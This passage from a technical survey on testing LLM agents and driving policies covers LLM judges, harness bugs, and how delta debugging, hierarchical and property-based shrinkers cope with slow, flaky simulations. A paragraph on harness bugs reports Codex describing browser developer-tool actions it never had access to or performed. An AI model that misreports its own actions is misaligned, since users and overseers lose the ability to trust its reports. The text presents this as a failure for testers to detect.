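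*When Fuzzing Becomes Agentic*, a workshop paper by Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), proposes this kind of coverage for the software that agents act through. Their tool, ASA-Fuzz, uses LLMs to read a program's source code, choose the variables that define its state, and add code to record them. LLMs also write mutations that respect the program's rules. The fuzzer keeps any input that reaches a state no earlier input reached.

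The only case study is a chess program, in which a state is an arrangement of the pieces. In two hours, ASA-Fuzz reached over 100,000 arrangements, 929 times as many as AFL++. Its typical input contained about 25 moves that changed the board, compared with about 3 for AFL++. AFL++ covered slightly more of the program's code, about 470 jumps compared with 450, probably because it exercised the many ways the program rejects an illegal move. Someone who wanted to test long, legal games would therefore have picked the wrong fuzzer by comparing code coverage.

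Yin and colleagues didn't test an LLM agent. They also report how many arrangements the fuzzers reached, but not whether any fuzzer triggered the program's known bug, which requires moving a knight off the board. It would be useful to know, because reaching more memories did little to expose failures in the U-Fuzz results.

### How far to trust an LLM judge

When no program can check a property, testers usually ask an LLM to judge the run. Ma and colleagues tested how well their judge works. It reads the whole run, including every tool call, because an agent may refuse a request in words and carry it out anyway, or give a harmless answer after sending out private data. The judge must base any finding of failure on something the agent did.

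A human labelled 200 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The published rates imply that 50 of these runs contained a real failure, and that the judge caught 48 of them and wrongly reported a failure in 5 of the other 150. The judge's F1 score, which combines the share of its reports that are correct with the share of failures it catches, is therefore 93.2%.

Failures made up a quarter of that sample, but they are usually much rarer in fuzzing. Suppose 1% of 10,000 runs fail. At the same error rates, the judge would catch 96 of the 100 failures and raise about 330 false alarms among the 9,900 good runs, so fewer than one in four of its reports would be real. The error rates might be lower in practice, because many ordinary runs are easier to judge than security tests and newer models may judge better. Still, a tester who expects rare failures should measure the false-alarm rate on good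 runs, because a judge can get a high F1 score on a sample with many failures even when that rate is too high for fuzzing.

Better evidence can make judging easier. *SpecOps* (Ahmed, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides testing among several LLM agents. Some design the test and set up the files or emails it needs, one operates the agent under test through its screen, and another inspects the results before a judge decides. In one test, an email assistant sent the requested reply but signed it "[your name]". SpecOps found this by opening the sent message instead of relying on the assistant's report. Test scripts that an LLM wrote in advance often omitted such checks.

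In 99 tests of five real agents, human annotators confirmed 164 of SpecOps's bug reports, rejected 15, and found 26 bugs that it had missed. Of the two baselines, the scripts found 13 confirmed bugs and the general-purpose agent AutoGPT found none. But the scripts delivered the task to the agent in only about half of the tests, and AutoGPT in 11%, so much of the gap comes from trouble operating the software rather than recognising bugs. SpecOps runs one test per feature, with no mutation or coverage feedback, so these results don't show how it would perform inside a fuzzing loop.

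### Failures in the surrounding code

A judge that examines only the model's output can miss failures in the harness. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) covers 3,037 bug reports from two coding assistants, Codex and Gemini-CLI, and two agent-building toolkits, LangChain and CrewAI. In 255 of these reports, the bug appeared only when the model behaved in a particular way and the harness handled that behaviour badly.

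In one case, Gemini-CLI's model wrote a valid message describing a code change, with some words between backticks. The harness passed the message through the shell, which treated those words as a command and dropped them from the text. The model had done nothing wrong, so better training was not the obvious fix.

Of the 255 bugs, 108 were silent errors, in which the agent seemed to work normally but gave a wrong result. Another 71 were crashes, 34 showed the user a raw error message, 33 made the agent repeat the same action, and 9 made it hang. AFL's oracle, which detects only crashes and hangs, would have caught at most 80 of the 255. The true share of silent errors is probably higher, because users can report only the errors they notice.

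In one silent error, Codex described starting an application, opening the browser's developer tools and inspecting a network request. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the harness had no record of the calls. This error closely resembles a false report that a file has been saved. Comparing the actions an agent describes with the log of its tool calls would catch this kind of failure without judging the quality of its work.

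The same model behaviour can cause different symptoms in different harnesses. When the model passed unexpected values to a tool, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 cases. Gemini-CLI often returned the error to the model, which kept retrying in 13 of 29 cases. CrewAI showed a raw error message in 5 of 7 cases. A failure found with one harness may look different, or disappear, when the same model runs in another.

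A tester can examine the harness separately by replacing the model with a mock, which returns prepared responses. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services do this. In their test of a driver's assistant, prepared responses take the conversation through a vehicle check. The real model takes over when the customer asks for winter tyres, and the test checks the log to see whether the model called the booking tool with the right appointment. The prepared part is fast, incurs no model charges and is the same every time. Developers can also use the record of a customer's complaint to recreate the situation that caused it.

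Kohl and colleagues offer only qualitative evidence that this improves testing, and they write their tests by hand. But a fuzzer could use the same technique to send a harness thousands of awkward responses, such as empty replies, missing values or text with backticks. This would show how the harness handles each one, though not how often a real model would produce it.

### How far shrinking has come

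Suppose a fuzzer finds that the office assistant reports notes.txt as saved when the disk is full. The failing test case has 12 files, 30 stored memories and five earlier messages. A developer would much rather have a test case with only one message, one file and the disk error. Very little published work shrinks failing test cases for agents in this way. The closest studies shrink a single prompt or shorten the record of a run.

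*DDOR* (2026) looks for the part of a prompt that makes a model refuse a harmless request. It uses delta debugging, which removes pieces of the input and tests what is left. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses the same method to cut down the worked examples in a prompt. In both, the model only has to answer each shortened prompt, and there are no tools or files that a deletion could disturb.

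Work on full agent runs mostly helps people understand the record:

- *TrajAudit* (2026) hides tool output that seems unrelated to the failure. Such output often makes up more than 70% of the record of a coding agent's run.
- *CodeTracer* (2026) looks for the earliest stage at which a run went critically wrong.
- *DoVer* (2025) makes a minimal change to a failed run and reruns it to see whether the result improves.

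The first two save reading time, but anyone who wants to reproduce the failure still needs all 12 files and 30 memories. *DoVer* minimises the correction, so it produces a better run rather than a smaller failing test. The survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) divides work on debugging agents into managing records of runs, analysing failures and fixing them. It does not list shrinking a failing test as an area.

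Shrinking a task by deleting text can change what counts as correct. Suppose the user says, "Save the notes as notes.txt, but don't overwrite an existing file", and the agent overwrites one. If the shrinker deletes the second half of the sentence, overwriting may be acceptable, but an oracle that only compares the file before and after will still report a failure. The developer then gets a test for a rule that is no longer in the task. The property about saved files avoids this problem, because reporting an unsaved file as saved is wrong whatever the task says.

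For properties that do depend on the task, a shrinker could borrow a check from U-Fuzz. One of U-Fuzz's mutations shortens "Based on the information stored earlier, where does Emma live?" to "Where does Emma live?". U-Fuzz accepts the shorter question only if it still asks for the same fact under the same conditions. Meng and colleagues use this check to find failures, but a shrinker could use it to decide which deletions it may try.

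Later tool calls also depend on earlier ones. The office assistant might look up Priya, learn that she is contact 17, and use that number to send her the summary. If a shrinker deletes the lookup from the recorded run, the agent sends the summary to a number it never looked up. It is safer to delete things the tester set up, such as other contacts, files or memories, and rerun the agent. But deleting contacts might turn Priya into contact 3, so a recorded model response that mentions contact 17 would no longer match her number. With the real model, the agent may act differently on each run, so a single rerun may not show whether the failure is still there.

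Rerunning an agent is also slow and expensive. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026) note that editing a recorded run and replaying it takes one rerun for each event examined. In *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, they instead predict which replays are worth running. SpecOps took about seven and a half minutes and cost 73 cents per test. At those rates, trying 30 smaller versions of a failing test once each would take nearly four hours and cost about $22.

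If an LLM judges each rerun, the chance of at least one mistake also grows with the number of reruns. Suppose a shrinker tries 20 smaller versions, none of which reproduces the failure. If the judge's errors are independent and occur at the false-alarm rate in Ma and colleagues' sample, it has about a 49% chance of wrongly accepting at least one version. The shrinker would then continue from a test case that no longer triggers the failure. For the office assistant, a few lines of code can check whether notes.txt exists, so the LLM only has to judge whether the agent claimed to have saved it.

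## Shrinking a failing test

A tester building a shrinker has to decide which versions of a failing test case the shrinker should try and what counts as simpler. Both choices are harder when testing an agent than when testing a file parser.

### Deleting chunks with ddmin

Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, describe ddmin, the standard form of delta debugging. It takes a failing list of elements, such as characters, lines or road users, and works as follows:

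1. Split the list into n chunks of roughly equal size, starting with n = 2.
2. Run each chunk by itself. If one fails, throw away the rest of the list and return to step 1 with that chunk and n = 2.
3. Otherwise, run each complement, which is the list without one of the chunks. If one fails, continue from step 2 with that complement and n − 1 chunks (but at least 2), so that the chunks stay the same size.
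4. If no complement fails either, double n, up to one chunk per element, and return to step 1.
5. Stop when every chunk is a single element and nothing in steps 2 and 3 fails.

A run can also be unresolved, for example because the simulator rejects the scene. The algorithm then moves on, as it does after a pass.

In a made-up scene with eight other road users, the braking policy's vehicle hits the truck only when road users 3 and 6 are both present. The table shows every run, omitting repeats of sets that ddmin has already tried.

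| Run | Road users present | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Safe | |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | Safe | Split into four chunks |
| 3 | 1, 2 | Safe | |
| 4 | 3, 4 | Safe | |
| 5 | 5, 6 | Safe | |
| 6 | 7, 8 | Safe | Try complements |
| 7 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Crash | Drop 1 and 2 |
| 8 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | Safe | |
| 9 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | Crash | Drop 7 and 8, then split into single road users |
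| 10 | 3 | Safe | |
| 11 | 4 | Safe | |
| 12 | 5 | Safe | |
| 13 | 6 | Safe | Try complements |
| 14 | 4, 5, 6 | Safe | |
| 15 | 3, 5, 6 | Crash | Drop 4 |
| 16 | 3, 6 | Crash | Drop 5 and stop |

The method described earlier for driving scenes, which removes one vehicle at a time, would reach {3, 6} in eight runs, so ddmin can be slower on a short list. It is faster when the list is long and only a few elements matter.

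In the best case, one element causes the failure whatever else is present. Every split then discards half the list, and ddmin needs at most 2 log₂ k runs for k elements. In the worst case, it needs k² + 3k runs. Every run is unresolved until the chunks are single elements, which takes 4k runs. After that, only the last complement fails in each round, so ddmin removes one element at a time, which takes another k² − k runs. For eight road users, the limits are 6 runs in the best case and 88 in the worst. For 1,000 elements, they are about 20 and 1,003,000.

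Zeller and Hildebrandt's results varied widely with the input. A graphics program crashed on a million random characters, and ddmin reduced these to a single character in 24 runs. Another program, flex, crashed only on inputs with more than 2,000 suitable characters. ddmin reduced its input to 2,122 characters in 494 runs, then took over 10,000 more to remove one more character. At about 20 seconds per run, roughly the speed Kang and colleagues achieved in CARLA, 10,000 runs would take more than two days.

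### A minimal scene may not be the smallest

The result of ddmin is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single element makes the failure disappear. In the example, the car stops safely if either number 3 or number 6 is missing.

Now suppose number 8 is a fast car stuck behind number 7, a slow van. Without the van, number 8 cuts in front of the ego vehicle and causes a crash by itself, so the smallest failing scene is {8}. But none of the 16 runs includes number 8 without number 7, so ddmin makes the same runs as before and returns {3, 6}. Removing more road users from {3, 6} can't produce {8}, because number 8 is already gone.

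The result also depends on the order of the list. If numbers 4 and 8 swapped places, the first run would contain 1, 2, 3 and 8 and would crash. The algorithm would reach {8} in five runs.

Guaranteeing that a failing scene is the smallest possible, the global minimum, can require testing nearly every subset of its road users. Eight road users have 256 subsets, and 30 have over a billion. *HDD* (Misherghi and Su, 2006) proves that finding the global minimum is NP-complete for inputs arranged as a tree, so no known method solves every case quickly.

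*Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) describes a shortcut for cases where every subset of a passing set also passes. The shrinker can then skip any subset of a set that has already passed. This would avoid eight of the 16 runs in the original example. But the assumption fails once number 8 can crash the car, because {8} fails even though {7, 8} passes.

A developer might also object that {8} is a different failure. Zeller and Hildebrandt found that a shrinker accepting any crash can drift from one bug to another. When they required the program to crash at the same place in its code, the minimised inputs for three of their six programs became longer. *Application of property-based testing tools for metamorphic testing* (2022) reports the same kind of drift in QuickCheck.

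For a driving policy, the oracle could require the car to hit the same object with the same part of its body. The crash with number 8 would then no longer count as the original collision with the truck. But requiring the same speed and position at impact would reject almost every reduction, because those values change whenever the traffic does.

### Reducing a structured scene level by level

In a real scene, each vehicle may have several manoeuvres, each with a time and a speed. If all these items are in one flat list, ddmin may keep a swerve but delete the cyclist who performs it. The simulator then rejects the scene, so the attempt doesn't show which items the failure depends on.

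Misherghi and Su's hierarchical delta debugging (HDD) avoids many of these attempts by arranging the input as a tree and running ddmin on one level at a time. In a traffic scene, it might work like this:

1. The top level contains three groups: traffic in the ego vehicle's lane, oncoming traffic and people on the pavement. The crash needs only the first group, so HDD deletes the other two with everything in them.
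2. The next level contains the individual road users in the remaining group. HDD deletes all of them except the cyclist.
3. The last level contains the cyclist's manoeuvres. HDD deletes all of them except the swerve.

The number of runs HDD needs grows only with the logarithm of the input's size if the tree is balanced and exactly one branch matters at each point. If the tree is a flat list, HDD has the same worst case as ddmin. The table compares the two methods on C programs that crashed a compiler and a document that crashed a web browser.

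| Failing input | Original size | ddmin runs | HDD runs | Size after ddmin | Size after HDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bug.c | 277 tokens | 680 | 86 | 53 | 51 |
| boom7.c | 420 tokens | 3,727 | 144 | 102 | 57 |
| cache.c | 25,011 tokens | 1,743 | 191 | 62 | 61 |
| ms-tour.xsl | 433 lines | 1,092 | 124 | 92 | 8 |

For the last input, ddmin had to work line by line because the character-level version ran out of memory. Its 92-line result contained many pairs of opening and closing tags unrelated to the crash. The result was still 1-minimal because deleting only one tag of a pair made the document invalid. The value of 1-minimality therefore depends on what the tester treats as a single element.

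HDD doesn't guarantee a 1-minimal result, because it never returns to a higher level. Suppose the cyclist has an instruction to wait at a traffic light. HDD has to keep the light while that instruction exists. If it deletes the instruction at a lower level, the light becomes unnecessary but stays in the scene. Misherghi and Su's variant HDD* repeats the process until it can't remove anything more. On boom7.c, HDD* reduced the result from 57 tokens to 19 but raised the total runs from 144 to 304.

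According to the chapter *Hierarchical Delta Debugging*, a later tool, Perses, tries deleting the largest remaining subtree first instead of going through the levels in order. In *Generalizing and Criticizing Delta Debugging*, Regehr suggests replacing part of an input instead of deleting it. In a driving scene, for example, a shrinker could replace a cyclist's winding path with a straight one, which keeps the cyclist but removes a lot of detail.

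### Shrinking values and recorded choices

Deleting elements can't simplify a speed of 19.73 metres per second. QuickCheck simplifies values with a separate shrinking function for each type of data. The function for whole numbers proposes smaller numbers, and the one for lists proposes shorter lists and lists in which one element is simpler. Keles, Miao and Lampropoulos (2026), in *Evaluating Shrinking (Experience Report)*, explain that QuickCheck tries these proposals in order, moves to the first one that still fails, and never goes back. The order of the proposals can therefore determine which failing input it ends with.

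Type-directed shrinking uses only a value's type, such as the fact that a gap is a number, and not the rules by which the generator chose it. Suppose the generator produces only cases in which the car can stop, and the policy fails at 20 metres per second with a gap of 26 metres. The shrinker then tries a gap of 10 metres. The car needs 25 metres to stop, so it crashes, and the shrinker replaces a real mistake with a collision that no policy could avoid.

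The tester can prevent this by repeating the generator's rules in the shrinker or by checking every proposal against them. *Ephyra* (Keles, 2026) describes a library that tests shrinkers for this problem. For each generated input (10,000 by default), the library checks whether the shrinker's first 64 proposals are valid.

Hypothesis instead shrinks the random choices behind the test case. In the braking example, a generator could draw a speed v and a spare distance m, then set the gap to v²/16 + m. The failing case comes from the choices 20 and 1, which give a gap of 26 metres. If the shrinker changes the 20 to 8, the generator recalculates the gap as 5 metres. The car needs 4 metres to stop from 8 metres per second, so it can still avoid a collision.

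The same method works for lists. Before each road user, the generator could draw a 1 to add another or a 0 to stop. A complete record might then be:

20, 1, 1, cyclist, 1, van, 0

Deleting "1, van" leaves a valid record for a scene with only the cyclist. MacIver and Donaldson recommend this design because the shrinker can remove an item by deleting one continuous stretch of the record. If the generator drew the number of road users first, the shrinker would have to lower that number and delete the matching choices at the same time.

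Hypothesis chooses the shorter of two records. If they have the same length, it chooses the one with the smaller value at the first point where they differ. This is called shortlex order. The version that MacIver and Donaldson describe applies the same order to bits.

Every proposal therefore obeys the generator's rules, but it may break rules that the tester never wrote into the generator. If the generator can put two cars in the same place, the shrinker can too. Changing one choice may also change what the later ones mean. If a cyclist uses two numbers and a van uses one, turning the cyclist into a van leaves a spare number that the generator will read as its next choice. The resulting scene is valid but may look quite different.

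The shrinker also can't produce anything smaller than the generator's smallest possible output. MacIver and Donaldson tested this with a generator of C programs whose smallest possible output was 410 bytes. Hypothesis reduced the failing programs from an average of 1,964 bytes to 812, while ordinary delta debugging reduced them to 345. However, Hypothesis tested fewer programs per reduction, an average of 762 compared with 3,139 for delta debugging.

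Keles and colleagues compared QuickCheck with two other Haskell libraries, Hedgehog and Falsify, which both use the generator to shrink inputs. They found the smallest failing inputs by exhaustive search where they could, then measured how far each library's results were from those inputs. With generators that produced only valid inputs, QuickCheck came closest on two kinds of search tree, but Falsify did better on programs in a small typed language. QuickCheck was usually faster.

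Those tests ran very quickly, and Keles and colleagues note that wasted attempts matter more when each test is slow. With the same kind of generator, 26–56% of Hedgehog's proposals still failed the test, compared with 5–12% of QuickCheck's and 2–3% of Falsify's. At 20 seconds per simulation, ten successful reductions would take 6 to 13 minutes at Hedgehog's rate and 28 to 67 minutes at QuickCheck's. Falsify also keeps proposals valid by shrinking through the generator, but it would need about two hours or more, so validity alone is not enough to make shrinking efficient.

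All these shrinkers can stop at a failing input that isn't the simplest one. MacIver (2020) discusses a test that takes three integers, for which Hypothesis sometimes reported (0, 4, 0), sometimes (5, 6, 5), and once (−114, −114, −26354). The first is probably the simplest failing input.

Values that have to change together are particularly hard to shrink. MacIver (2018), in *A pathological example for test-case reduction*, describes a test that fails only if two numbers differ by at most one. Suppose a crash requires a cyclist and a van to be within a metre of each other, and they start 40 and 41 metres away. Moving only one of them to zero prevents the crash, so a shrinker that changes one distance at a time needs at least 41 runs to bring both to zero. A shrinker that can change both at once could do it in one run.

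When a test case shrinks, its expected result may have to change too. Guo, Ouyang and Siy (2015), in *Semantics-based Automated Web Testing*, tested an airport's online parking calculator. When their tool removes part of a failing test, it also recalculates the correct price. Similarly, a policy tester has to recheck whether the failure is still avoidable, because a planner's safe route through the original scene may not be safe after the traffic changes.

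### What "smaller" means for an agent

A text file can reasonably be called smaller if it has fewer characters. A test case for an agent can be simpler in several ways, and the simplest version by one measure may be more complex by another.

On an ordinary street with five road users besides the truck, the car starts 60 metres from the truck at 15 metres per second and stops safely. In each of the three test cases below, the policy never brakes and the car hits the truck.

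| Test case | Other road users | Length of run | Awkward numbers | Changes to the ordinary street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cyclist only, 20 m/s, gap 60 m | 1 | 3 s | None | 5 |
| B: all five road users, 15 m/s, gap 60 m, cyclist 0.37 m closer | 5 | 4 s | 0.37 m | 1 |
| C: cyclist and van, 20 m/s, gap 26.3 m | 2 | 1.3 s | 26.3 m | 5 |

Case A has the fewest road users and the roundest numbers. Case C has the shortest run, which saves time if the developer needs to repeat it often. Case B is the least tidy but the closest to ordinary traffic, so it would be the most useful in an argument about whether the failure could happen on a real road.

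A shrinker that prefers "rounder" numbers needs a definition of "round". MacIver and Donaldson point out that if a shrinker just moves decimal numbers towards zero, it treats 5 × 10⁻³²⁴ as the simplest non-zero value. They gave Hypothesis a special encoding so that it would prefer 1.0. In a driving test, roundness also depends on the units, since 50 kilometres per hour is about 13.89 metres per second.

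The tester can use ddmin unchanged to look for something like case B. Zeller and Hildebrandt define its elements as changes that turn a passing run into a failing one. For a file, the passing run is usually an empty input, so removing changes makes the file shorter. For a car, the passing run can be the ordinary street, and the elements can be changes such as moving the cyclist, removing the van or adding rain. The algorithm then undoes as many of these changes as it can.

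The tester also has to combine the measures into one order. If a shrinker accepts an improvement on any measure, it might move from A to C because the run is shorter, then back to A because there are fewer road users, and never stop. One solution is to rank the measures, for example by comparing the number of road users first and using run length only to break ties. That order would choose A, while putting length first would choose C. Keles' library checks for endless loops by repeatedly taking the first proposal and checking that no value repeats.

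### Removing an early event

An early event is hard to delete from a driving scene because the policy has reacted to it and every later state depends on that reaction.

For example, a car is cruising at 20 metres per second. After one second, a pedestrian steps off the kerb and back. The policy brakes at 4 metres per second squared for half a second, then continues at 18 metres per second. Four seconds into the run, after the car has travelled 74.5 metres, a cyclist swerves into its side.

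If the shrinker removes the pedestrian, the car never slows down. When the cyclist swerves, the car is 5.5 metres further along and already past. The run is safe, so the shrinker puts the pedestrian back. The developer may then spend hours studying how the policy reacts to pedestrians, although this one affected only the car's timing.

Cleve and Zeller had a similar problem with ordinary software when they used ddmin to skip individual steps of a short calculation. Later steps depended on earlier ones, so most of the first attempts printed a wrong answer or none. ddmin first succeeded in reducing the calculation after about 50 of the 176 runs.

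One remedy is to trigger events by distance instead of time. If the cyclist swerves when the car is a metre away, removing the pedestrian no longer prevents the car and cyclist from meeting, although the car will be travelling slightly faster. Alternatively, the shrinker could remove the pedestrian and, in the same proposal, make the swerve earlier, at about 3.7 seconds, when the car now reaches the same spot.

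Restarting from a saved state avoids more of the problem. The tester saves the simulator's state at three seconds, when the car is moving at 18 metres per second and the pedestrian is behind it, and starts later runs from there. The shrinker can then delete the pedestrian without affecting the timing, because the saved speed and position already reflect the earlier braking. Each run up to the collision also takes one second of simulated time instead of four.

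Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) shrink failing tests of a lift system and a mobile robot in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*. A lift test can cover a full day and thousands of passengers, most of whom have nothing to do with the failure. Their method looks for stable states in the run and uses them as starting points for the reduction, so it doesn't have to simulate the whole day every time.

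The saved state has to be complete, including the speeds of other vehicles, which the driving tool Foresee left out. If the policy remembers earlier observations, the tester has to save that memory too. Otherwise the policy may act differently starting at the first step.

A restart can also produce a state that the agent would never reach by itself. After the shrinker deletes the pedestrian, the car starts at 18 metres per second on a street where this policy would normally drive at 20. The mismatch can grow if the shrinker also simplifies the saved state. Suppose it finds a crash that starts at 20 metres per second, 26 metres from a stationary truck. The car needs 25 metres to stop, so another policy could avoid the collision. But if this policy always slows to 15 metres per second before it gets within 30 metres of a truck, it will never reach that state by itself.

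The failure may still matter. If a human driver can switch the system on at any moment, the policy might well take control 26 metres from a truck. If the policy always drives from the start of the journey, the tester should look for an ordinary starting point from which it reaches roughly the same state. Not finding one doesn't prove the state is unreachable, but the developer should know that the failure has appeared only after a restart.

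## Shrinking when the outcome varies between runs

The shrinkers described so far mostly accept or reject a reduced test case based on a single run. When outcomes vary between runs, the result of that run may be due to chance.

Suppose a reduced braking scene still causes a collision, but only in 20% of runs. A shrinker that runs it once will wrongly reject it four times out of five. The chance that n runs all end safely is 0.8ⁿ, so 14 runs miss the failure about 4% of the time. That sounds acceptable for one decision, but over 20 such decisions the chance of at least one mistake is

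1 − (1 − 0.8¹⁴)²⁰ ≈ 59%

Bringing this below 5% takes 27 runs per decision. For 20 decisions that makes 540 runs, or three hours at 20 seconds each.

Wrongly accepting a reduced scene can do more harm than wrongly rejecting one, which only leaves the scene larger than necessary. If the shrinker keeps any scene that crashes at least once in 27 runs, it has a 24% chance of keeping one that crashes only 1% of the time, and the developer could receive a small scene that almost never fails. A shrinker therefore has to estimate how often a reduced scene fails, not just whether it can fail.

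### How much driving simulators vary

In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) measured how often this problem arises. They call a test hard flaky if it passes in some runs and fails in others. They also measured soft flakiness, the difference between a test's highest and lowest scores across runs. If a car stops 3 metres from a truck in one run and 8 metres away in another, the soft flakiness is 5 metres. Both runs pass, so the test isn't hard flaky.

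They ran 1,000 random tests ten times each in four setups. In a fifth, with the end-to-end system TransFuser, they ran only 100 tests because each run took 12 minutes. The table shows the share of hard-flaky tests for each requirement.

| Setup | Stay in lane | Avoid other vehicles | Avoid fixed objects | Reach destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 6.0% | 6.6% | 16.3% | 4.0% |
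| CARLA, Pylot (modular) | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, TransFuser | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 66.9% | 74.4% | 32.8% | 22.7% |
| BeamNG, empty single-lane road | 0.9% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Amini and colleagues conclude that modular systems are less flaky than end-to-end ones, because a conventional controller can smooth out small errors from the networks. The lane-keeping results fit this conclusion, but the end-to-end system, TransFuser, was slightly less flaky than the modular one, Pylot, at avoiding other vehicles.

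The last two rows are more relevant to shrinking. Both used the same simulator and driver, but flakiness in lane keeping was far lower on the empty road. The setups also differed in road shape and in how lane keeping was measured, so traffic may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests that removing traffic from a failing scene could make its outcome more stable.

Flaky failures can't all be dismissed as simulator glitches. Two of the researchers watched repeated runs of 40 flaky tests, and 28 showed ordinary variation, such as a car hitting another vehicle in some runs and narrowly missing it in others. In 11 tests a vehicle became unstable, for example by suddenly spinning round. Only one test showed a physically impossible event, in which the streets disappeared.

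Repeating tests is a poor way to find new failures, although a shrinker has to do it. With Pylot, a search that ran 1,000 tests ten times each found 66 that violated the distance requirement at least once, while a search that ran each test once found 19. But the first search used ten times as many simulations. At the single-run rate, running 10,000 different tests once each would have found about 190 failing tests.

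The larger gains reported for CARLA's built-in driver are hard to believe. Running each test ten times found 645 that violated the distance requirement, while running each test once found none. Yet only 6.6% of tests in that setup gave mixed results, so most of the 645 should have failed every time.

Other measurements confirm that CARLA varies between runs. In *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) found that 31.3% of benchmark scenarios were potentially flaky in CARLA and none were in MetaDrive, another driving simulator. In a later study of the same two simulators, Osikowicz and colleagues found that 43.6% of scenarios were flaky.

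### What a fixed seed solves and what it hides

A random seed is the number from which a program generates its sequence of random numbers. If all the randomness in a test comes from that sequence, fixing the seed makes every run of the same test identical. One run is then enough for ddmin to decide whether a reduced test still fails, as with ordinary software.

Amini and colleagues fixed the seeds they could control and made the simulators wait for the driving system at each step, but the outcomes still varied. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) explains why. A game engine divides its work among several processor cores and the graphics chip. The order in which they finish can change from run to run, and a seed doesn't control it. Rounding errors are the same when a calculation is done in the same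 order, but adding the same decimal numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total.

In their CARLA tests, the paths of vehicles and pedestrians deviated from their average by up to 59 centimetres, enough to change whether a car hits a cyclist. The deviation stayed within 1 centimetre only when the computer ran at 75% of its capacity or less and each run stopped at the first collision. A tester can therefore reduce the variation by running fewer simulations at once, but this makes shrinking slower.

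Even when a seed removes all variation between repeats, deleting something from the scene can change which random numbers the remaining objects receive. Suppose the simulator draws one number for each road user in turn, and a number above 0.8 makes that road user swerve. The seed gives 0.9 to the van and 0.2 to the cyclist. If the shrinker deletes the van, the cyclist receives the 0.9 and swerves into the car. Giving each road user a separate seed prevents this.

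A fixed seed also hides how often a test fails. Suppose the car hits the truck in 60% of runs with the cyclist present and in 5% without the cyclist. Under some seeds, the car crashes either way. A shrinker using one of those seeds will delete the cyclist and return a scene that fails on every replay with that seed, but in only 5% of runs with new seeds. Replaying recorded model outputs for an LLM agent carries the same risk.

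It is safer to test each reduction under the same set of seeds, say 30, and count the failures. The tester should then run the final scene with seeds the shrinker hasn't used, because the shrinker may have kept deletions that happened to work under the original 30.

### Delta debugging with repeated runs

When seeds can't remove the variation, the shrinker has to compare failure rates. Valle and colleagues, whose use of stable states came up in the previous section, built a version of delta debugging for this. It works as follows:

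1. Run the original test repeatedly and group its failures into clusters, because the same test may fail in different ways. Choose the largest cluster.
2. Cut off everything after the chosen failure.
3. Start the test halfway through what is left, and run this shorter version 30 times.
4. Use Fisher's exact test to compare how often the shorter and original versions produce the chosen failure.
5. Use the Mann–Whitney test to check whether the failures themselves look similar, for example in where they happen.
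6. If the shorter version passes both checks, move the starting point later. Otherwise, move it earlier. Halve the size of the move each time, and stop when it is less than one element.

For a list of 4,000 to 8,000 passengers, this takes about 12 decisions of 30 runs each, or 360 runs. At 12 minutes per run, as with TransFuser, a single decision would take six hours.

The first step assumes that the most frequent failure matters most. If a car scrapes the kerb in 40% of runs and hits a pedestrian in 2%, the method will shrink the test case for the scrape. The clusters also depend on the clustering algorithm. K-means, a common choice, split failures of the rover described below into three groups even though they varied by only about 5 centimetres, so the researchers switched to an algorithm that put them in one group.

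Valle and colleagues also tried two variants that need less computation. The first runs each shorter version only once. If the chosen failure appears and its measurements are close enough to the original ones, the shrinker accepts the reduction for now. It makes 30 runs only when a single run doesn't reproduce the failure, or to confirm the final result. If the 30 runs don't confirm a version, the shrinker returns to earlier ones until it can confirm one. The second variant adds an initial step that looks for a starting point among the stable states that all the original runs share.

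The researchers tested all three on two systems:

- **Lift dispatcher:** software from the lift company Orona that decides which lift answers each call. It uses a randomised search, while the building simulator itself is deterministic. The six tests covered full days with 3,105 to 6,558 passengers.
- **Rover:** a small robot that a neural network steers using camera images. It fails if it leaves the circuit. Here the variation comes mostly from the physics simulator and from delays in processing images and passing messages. The three tests used copies of Formula 1 circuits.

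They ran each variant ten times on each test. The table counts the statistically significant differences across the nine tests.

| Comparison | Shrinking time | Amount removed | How often the reduced test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-run variant against 30 runs per decision | Faster in 3 | More in 5 | More often in 1 |
| Stable-state variant against single-run variant | Slower in 1 | More in 1 | More often in 1 |

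The single-run variant also had a lower median time in all nine tests, so it is a clear improvement. The evidence for starting from stable states is weak, because with 27 comparisons in the second row, one or two significant results would be likely by chance. In one lift test, starting from stable states took 43 minutes longer on average.

### Why the shorter tests failed more reliably

The reduced tests generally reproduced the chosen failure more often than the originals did. For the single-run variant, the median reproduction rate was 100% on two of the rover's circuits and above 80% on the third.

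Valle and colleagues suggest that a long run gives random events more chances to prevent the failure. Suppose a failure in the evening requires the lifts to be in a certain arrangement, and each hour of random decisions has a 5% chance of upsetting it. The arrangement survives in about 60% of runs (0.95¹⁰) if the test starts ten hours before the failure, and in about 90% if it starts two hours before.

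This is plausible, but the researchers offer it as a hypothesis, and the method itself could also raise the failure rate. It rejects versions that fail much less often than the original but keeps those that fail more often. The rover also restarts from a position and heading recorded during a run. Suppose a delayed camera image pushes the rover towards the edge in 30% of runs, and it always leaves the circuit afterwards. A test that starts after the push will fail 100% of the time, even though the chance of failure over the whole circuit is still 30%. The developer can use that test to study why the rover doesn't recover, but it no longer includes the delayed image that caused the push.

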